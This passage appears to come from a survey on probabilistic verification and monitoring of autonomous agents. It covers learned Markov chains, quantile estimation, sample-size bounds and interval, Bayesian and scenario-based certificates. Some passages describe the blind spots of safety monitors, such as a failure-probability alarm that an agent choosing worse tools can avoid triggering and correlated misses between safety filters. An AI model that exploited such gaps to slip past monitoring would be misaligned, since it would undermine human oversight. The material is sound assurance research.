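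*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states with a decision tree that learns from the agent's logs to predict which tool it will use next. It drops the explicit reward model and checks only the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. An alarm based on the minimum probability of failure goes off only when even the best choice of tools would probably fail, so an agent that chooses worse tools can be likely to fail without triggering it.

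*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the only probabilistic study in the survey's count, learns a DTMC from recorded runs and uses PRISM to compute the probability that an agent will stay safe. In tests with a household agent, adding a warning to its prompt whenever this probability fell too low cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Some of the probabilities are rough, though an alarm can still be useful without precise ones. In the paper's stove example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed transitions, or 16.8%, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 22%.

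*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) comes closest to a distributional query. It fits a DTMC with two final states, success and failure, to an agent's recorded runs and computes the probability of success within d steps for every d. This is the distribution of X with a reward of 1 per step, where X = ∞ if the agent fails. On runs held back from the fitting, the computed curves were within 0.053 of the observed ones for all seven agent designs. But the runs were synthetic and generated by Markov chains, so the test shows that the method can recover such a chain but leaves open whether real agents behave like one.

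### Telling 10% from 9%

A learned model may need a lot of data to give a reliable quantile, because a small error in an estimated probability can change the quantile sharply. In the battery example, the delivery robot's 0.9-quantile drops from 13 to 9 when the chance b of a blocked aisle falls from 0.10 to 0.09, while the mean, 4 + 10b, falls only from 5 to 4.9.

The robot passes the shelf once per trip, so each trip gives one observation of the aisle. To tell the two values apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction, the standard formula requires

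$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\,\big(\sqrt{0.10 \cdot 0.90} + \sqrt{0.09 \cdot 0.91}\big)}{0.10 - 0.09}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}300$$

trips, or about 15 months of data at 20 trips a day. A sequential test, which looks at the evidence after every trip, would need about 4,500 on average.

Both figures assume that trips are independent. If a pallet that blocks the aisle stays there for ten trips on average, neighbouring trips give mostly the same information. The variance of the estimate is then 17 times as large, and the fixed test needs about 160,000 trips.

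The next table shows what an engineer could conclude from independent trips if exactly 10% of them were blocked and the other probabilities were known. The ranges come from 95% confidence intervals for b.

| Trips observed | Chance of a blocked aisle | Mean | 0.9-quantile | CVaR at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1–15.9% | 4.4–5.6 | 7–13 | 10.5–14.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.1–11.9% | 4.8–5.2 | 8–13 | 13.2–14.2 |
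| 10,000 | 9.4–10.6% | 4.9–5.1 | 10–13 | 13.8–14.1 |

After 10,000 trips, the mean and CVaR are nearly settled, but the quantile is still uncertain. It is 13 only if b is above 0.0991, and showing that would take about 450,000 trips.

When the probabilities come from data, it is safer to fix the battery's capacity and ask for the probability of completing a trip, because that probability changes smoothly with b. With a battery of 9 units, the robot completes 89.3% of trips if b is 0.10 and 90.3% if b is 0.09. The difference is small, but the two values fall on either side of 90%.

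### Intervals, inference and sampled certificates

One remedy is to put an interval in the model instead of a single probability. The program then computes the best and worst results over all values in the interval, as Storm did for the die in the orchard game. When an engineer is choosing what to buy, often only the worst case matters. A battery of 13 units is enough for 90% of trips as long as b, the probability that the aisle is blocked, is at most 0.199. If the aisle is blocked on 6 of the first 60 trips, the engineer can be 95% confident that b is within this limit. Sixty trips are therefore enough to choose a safe battery, though it takes 9,300 to find out whether a smaller one would do.

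Larger models need wider intervals, because more of them must be correct at once. To be 95% confident that 1,000 intervals are all correct, one needs 99.995% confidence in each, which makes them about twice as wide. Small errors can also grow along a run, which is a bigger problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues use a bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of a factor measuring this growth. In their models of a self-driving car, the factor is between 10 million and 100 million, so no realistic amount of driving would provide enough samples. They switched to a weaker guarantee and learned each model from 30 runs, which they say is far too few to certify it.

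A second remedy is statistical inference that combines data with expert knowledge. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that does this for systems made up of several models. Its example is a robot that helps a person put on a coat. The robot's success rate at picking up the coat depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so its designers have to estimate it from tests. One model turns the estimate into the probability of picking up the coat within 90 seconds, and a second model uses this to plan the dressing. Other models supply the accuracy of the camera system that judges whether the person is comfortable. The framework works out the order in which to solve the models, but an error in an early estimate carries over into later ones.

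Bayesian inference, one of the options in ULTIMATE, gives a probability distribution for b. If 100 of 1,000 trips are blocked and all values of b were equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 56% chance that b is above 0.0991. The quantile is therefore only slightly more likely than not to be 13, which a single estimate of 10% would not show.

The newest of the remedies covers expected rewards as well as probabilities. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, treat the uncertain probabilities as parameters. They draw parameter values at random, run a model checker for each, and fit a polynomial of degree d to the results, along with the smallest margin λ that covers every sampled error. With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is then wrong by more than λ on at most a share ε of the parameter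 values, if the number of draws is at least

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + m + 1\Big), \qquad m = \binom{n+d}{d},$$

where n is the number of parameters. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, one parameter and a quadratic require 345 runs of the model checker. Ten parameters and a cubic require 11,665.

The polynomial shows where in the parameter space a requirement may fail. The second part of the method calculates how many random tests are needed to find the failures. If requirement j fails on a share qⱼ of the parameter values, the expected number of failing requirements still undiscovered after k tests is the sum of (1 − qⱼ)ᵏ. For two requirements that fail on 5% and 2% of the values, 149 tests bring this number below 0.05.

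Chi and colleagues tested the method on ten families of benchmarks with up to five requirements each. The plain polynomial could overfit at the sample sizes the theorem prescribes, so they used a smoothed version and checked it against separate exact results. The shares ε and qⱼ also depend on how likely each parameter value is, and in the experiments they assumed that all values are equally likely. If a building's aisles are usually crowded, a certificate based on that assumption could miss the conditions that matter most there.

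For the delivery robot, a polynomial can match the mean exactly because the mean, 4 + 10b, is linear in b. It can't follow the quantile, which rises from 9 to 13 as b increases from 0.093 to 0.099. The method doesn't cover quantile queries, but it could handle the probability of completing a trip with a given battery.

### What the data cannot show

None of these remedies can add a state that nobody has thought of. The delivery robot with a 1% chance of a fatal fault on each trip has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without one. A model learned from those 300 trips would have no broken state, so it would give a finite mean, although the true mean is infinite.

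Whether the mean is finite then depends on how the tool treats transitions it has never observed. TriCEGAR treats them as impossible, so the mean is finite. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation for every transition that its designers consider possible. If they have listed a breakdown, its estimated probability after 300 trips is 1/303, or 0.33%, and the mean is infinite. The 0.99-quantile is finite in both cases, so it is the better query for such a model, but it still relies on somebody having listed the breakdown.

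The rewards in a generated model can also be wrong. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) uses an LLM to turn a description in plain language into the parts of an MDP for PRISM, including the reward functions. PRISM can compute an expected reward exactly for such a model, but it can't check whether the LLM gave each action a sensible reward.

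Assuming that events are independent can cause errors even if each probability is right. If two safety filters each miss 5% of violations, both miss one violation in 400 if their misses are independent, but one in 20 if they miss the same ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and these bounds hold whatever the correlations. The paper doesn't extend them to costs.

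Behaviour that depends on history is the hardest to detect from averages. Suppose an agent finishes easy tasks with probability 0.5 per step and hard ones with probability 0.05, and half its tasks are hard. A chain that doesn't record the difficulty will learn a probability of 1/11 per step. It gives the correct mean, 11 steps, but the wrong 0.9-quantile:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 0.9-quantile |
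|---|---|---|---|
| True mixture of tasks | 11 | 16.5 | 32 |
| Learned chain | 11 | 10.5 | 25 |

A limit of 25 steps would stop about 14% of the runs instead of the intended 10%, and nearly all of the stopped runs would be on hard tasks.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests runs for memory before accepting a chain fitted to them. On 15 sets of synthetic runs in which the next step depended on the last two, a comparison of finishing times rejected none of the fitted chains, while a test of whether the state before the current one helps to predict the next rejected all of them. If either test rejects a chain, the paper advises against using it without first splitting the data, redefining the states or choosing a richer model.
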